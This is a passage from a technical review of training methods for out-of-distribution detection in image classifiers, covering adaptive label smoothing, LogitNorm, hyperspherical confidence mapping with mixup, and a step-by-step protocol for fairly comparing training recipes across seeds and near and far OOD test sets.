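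Choi and Na also report beating outlier exposure by 16 points on CIFAR-100, but their version of outlier exposure reached only 71.8%, below the plain network's 77.3%. Yao and colleagues found that outlier exposure added more than 20 points on the same dataset, so Choi and Na's baseline was probably faulty. On CIFAR-10, where their outlier exposure worked, it was slightly better than Multiple Input Mixup. Their comparison with the plain network is more reliable than their comparison with outlier exposure.

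### Smoothing only the wrong classes

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that label smoothing harms detection only through its lower target for the correct class. Its equal targets for the wrong classes help classification, in their view, because they discourage the network from using features that wrong classes share. Their method keeps the one-hot label and adds a penalty for unequal probabilities among the classes that aren't predicted:

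$$L_{\text{ALS}} = L(y, p) + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne k^*} (p_k - \bar{p})^2} ,$$

where $k^*$ is the predicted class, $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the others and $\gamma$ is usually 5. The penalty applies only to training images that the network classifies correctly.

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.0025 for each of eight other classes. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the penalty is about 0.12. If the remaining 0.10 were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the penalty would be zero. The penalty also shrinks to zero as the probability of cat approaches 1, so this loss, unlike label smoothing, does not limit the largest logit.

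In tests by Xu and colleagues, the adaptive version of label smoothing kept the small gain in accuracy from ordinary label smoothing without making detection worse. They followed the open-set tests of Vaze and colleagues, training a small VGG network for 600 epochs on five random choices of known classes for each of five datasets. With plain training, accuracy averaged 94.83% and FPR95 by max logit, where lower is better, averaged 30.0%. Label smoothing gave 95.00% accuracy and 38.7% FPR95, and the adaptive version gave 95.03% and 29.3%.

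The adaptive loss improves detection much less over plain training than over label smoothing. Compared with plain training, it raised average AUROC from 93.62% to 93.74% by max logit and from 92.09% to 92.49% by softmax probability. On another dataset, photographs of diseased rice leaves, a ResNet-50 scored a max-logit AUROC of 91.4% with plain training, 80.6% with label smoothing and 92.2% with the adaptive loss.

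Label smoothing did improve detection with GradNorm, lowering average FPR95 from 43.5% to 38.5%, compared with 39.9% for the adaptive loss. But GradNorm on the smoothed network still performed much worse than max logit on a plain one, so switching to GradNorm would not make label smoothing a good choice for detection.

Adaptive label smoothing needs no outside images and adds only a short calculation to each training step. Xu and colleagues tested it with at most 20 known classes, so it is uncertain how well it would work on ImageNet. With a thousand classes, the probabilities of the classes other than the predicted one are usually tiny, and their standard deviation would be smaller still, so a larger $\gamma$ might be necessary.

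### LogitNorm

A plain network can keep lowering its loss on an image it already classifies correctly by making all the logits larger. LogitNorm normalises the logits during training, so the loss depends only on their proportions, not their overall size. It needs no outliers or blended images.

Xiong and colleagues include LogitNorm among the methods they compare with AugRevise. The table sets its AUROC beside that of plain training with the same score, the maximum softmax probability:

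| Known classes | Near, plain | Near, LogitNorm | Far, plain | Far, LogitNorm | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 92.33 | 90.73 | 96.74 | 95.06 | 94.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 78.47 | 77.76 | 81.53 | 77.26 | 76.34 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.66 | 90.13 | 93.04 | 86.37 | 86.04 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 74.62 | 85.23 | 91.54 | 76.18 | 76.45 |

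LogitNorm improves far-OOD detection on all four datasets, by between 2.9 and 6.3 points, but worsens near-OOD detection on three of them. Averaging the near-OOD and far-OOD results can hide this decline. On ImageNet-1K, the average would show a gain of 2.5 points, although a detector would do worse if its OOD inputs were mostly unseen species or similar products.

The changes in accuracy are all below one percentage point. The loss in error detection that Zhu and colleagues measured is a further drawback for anyone who wants to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs with one score.

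### A score that benefits from mixup

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) replaces the softmax altogether. The network predicts a magnitude $\hat{R}$ and a direction $\hat{d}$, and their product should equal the target. A one-hot target has a magnitude of 1, and its direction is a vector of length one that points to the correct class. With $R$ and $d$ for the correct values, the loss is

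$$L = \phi\big(R\,\lVert \hat{d} - d \rVert\big) + \phi\big(\hat{R} - R\big) + \gamma\,\phi\big(\lvert\, \lVert \hat{d} \rVert - 1 \,\rvert\big) ,$$

where $\phi$ is a penalty such as the square and $\gamma$ is a weight. Training encourages $\hat{d}$ to have length one but doesn't force it to. The uncertainty is the amount by which it fails:

$$U(x) = \hat{R}\,\big\lvert\, \lVert \hat{d} \rVert - 1 \,\big\rvert .$$

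If a network with two classes strongly predicts the first, $\hat{d}$ is close to (1, 0) and the uncertainty is close to zero. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5), the length of $\hat{d}$ is 0.71 and, with a magnitude of 1, the uncertainty is 0.29. A large uncertainty shows that the output is far from every class target, but an unfamiliar picture can still produce an output close to one of the targets and so have a low uncertainty.

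In the paper's appendix, mixup improved detection with this score but made it much worse with the energy score. In the main CIFAR-10 results, from five runs of a ResNet-18, adding mixup to training also raised this score's average AUROC from 85.0% to 89.4%.

The paper's explanation is that one-hot targets push outputs too strongly towards single classes, while blends teach the network to produce values in between. The formulas only partly support this. A 70/30 target has a magnitude of 0.76, and the program divides the target by that magnitude to get a direction of length one. A network that learned both the magnitude and the direction perfectly would therefore show no uncertainty on the blend. The benefit must come from the network's imperfect fit to the directions between classes, which the formulas don't predict.

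This result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that mixup always harms detection. However, the new score detects poorly without mixup, and even with mixup it stays below the 91.0% that a nearest-neighbour detector reaches in the same comparison. The new score's main practical advantage is speed, since it needs only one pass through the network and no stored training features. But it requires training a classifier with a different kind of output, so it can't improve an existing one.

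### A protocol for comparing training recipes

The tests of these methods use different networks, outliers, scores and training lengths, so their headline figures can't be ranked against each other. Someone choosing a recipe will usually have to run a comparison. Suppose a team trains a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 and wants to know whether to add CutMix. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train the plain recipe and the same recipe with CutMix, using at least three random seeds for each. Keep the network, the number of epochs and the weight decay the same. The baseline should include weight decay, since leaving it out greatly exaggerated CutMix's benefit in the open-set tests of Rabin and colleagues.
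2. Choose near-OOD and far-OOD test sets before looking at any results, and remove pictures that show a known class.
3. Set aside other OOD images for validation, from categories that don't appear in the test sets. Use only these and held-out familiar images to choose the mixing strength and the settings of each score.
4. Compute several scores on every network, such as max logit, softmax probability, GEN and nearest-neighbour distance. Refit the final layer and compute max logit again, to see whether any damage lies there or in the features.
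5. Run the chosen settings on the test sets once. Report accuracy, and give AUROC and FPR95 separately for near and far images.
6. Test the complete recipe as well, because the effects of single techniques don't simply add up.

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* illustrates the third step. The researchers tuned each method on held-out familiar images and held-out web pictures, after removing everything related to the test subjects. They tuned on one choice of known classes per dataset and reused the settings for the other two choices.

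Tuning on the test outliers would favour methods with more settings to adjust. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the best average AUROC came at a $\gamma$ of 1 or 5 with max logit, 10 with softmax probability and 20 with GradNorm. Picking the best $\gamma$ for each score from those results would overstate the method's performance on new data.

For the fifth step, the ImageNet-200 results of Xiong and colleagues show what the team might find:

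| Measurement | Plain | CutMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.37 | 86.30 | −0.07 |
| Max logit, near-OOD AUROC | 82.90 | 78.65 | −4.25 |
| Max logit, far-OOD AUROC | 91.11 | 86.25 | −4.86 |
| Nearest neighbour, near-OOD AUROC | 81.59 | 80.49 | −1.10 |
| Nearest neighbour, far-OOD AUROC | 91.49 | 89.81 | −1.68 |

In this case the team should leave CutMix out, because it lowers every detection result and doesn't raise accuracy. If the team had tested with nearest-neighbour distance alone, they would have seen a much smaller loss in detection. If CutMix had added two percentage points of accuracy, whether that gain was worth the loss in detection would have depended on which score the team used.

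Training with several random seeds shows whether a difference between techniques is larger than the variation between seeds. Suppose three plain networks have AUROC values of 86.8%, 87.0% and 87.3%, and three networks trained with a new technique have 86.5%, 86.9% and 87.1%. The averages differ by 0.2 points, but networks trained with the same recipe differ by up to 0.5 or 0.6 points. The team can't conclude that the technique harms detection, and should run more seeds if a 0.2-point difference would affect its decision.

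When a method trains on outliers, the team should also give the same outliers to every competing method that can use them, and check how closely the outliers resemble the test images. It should then repeat the test with OOD images unlike the training outliers, since the web photographs in the bird experiments helped models reject cars and aeroplanes but not unseen birds.
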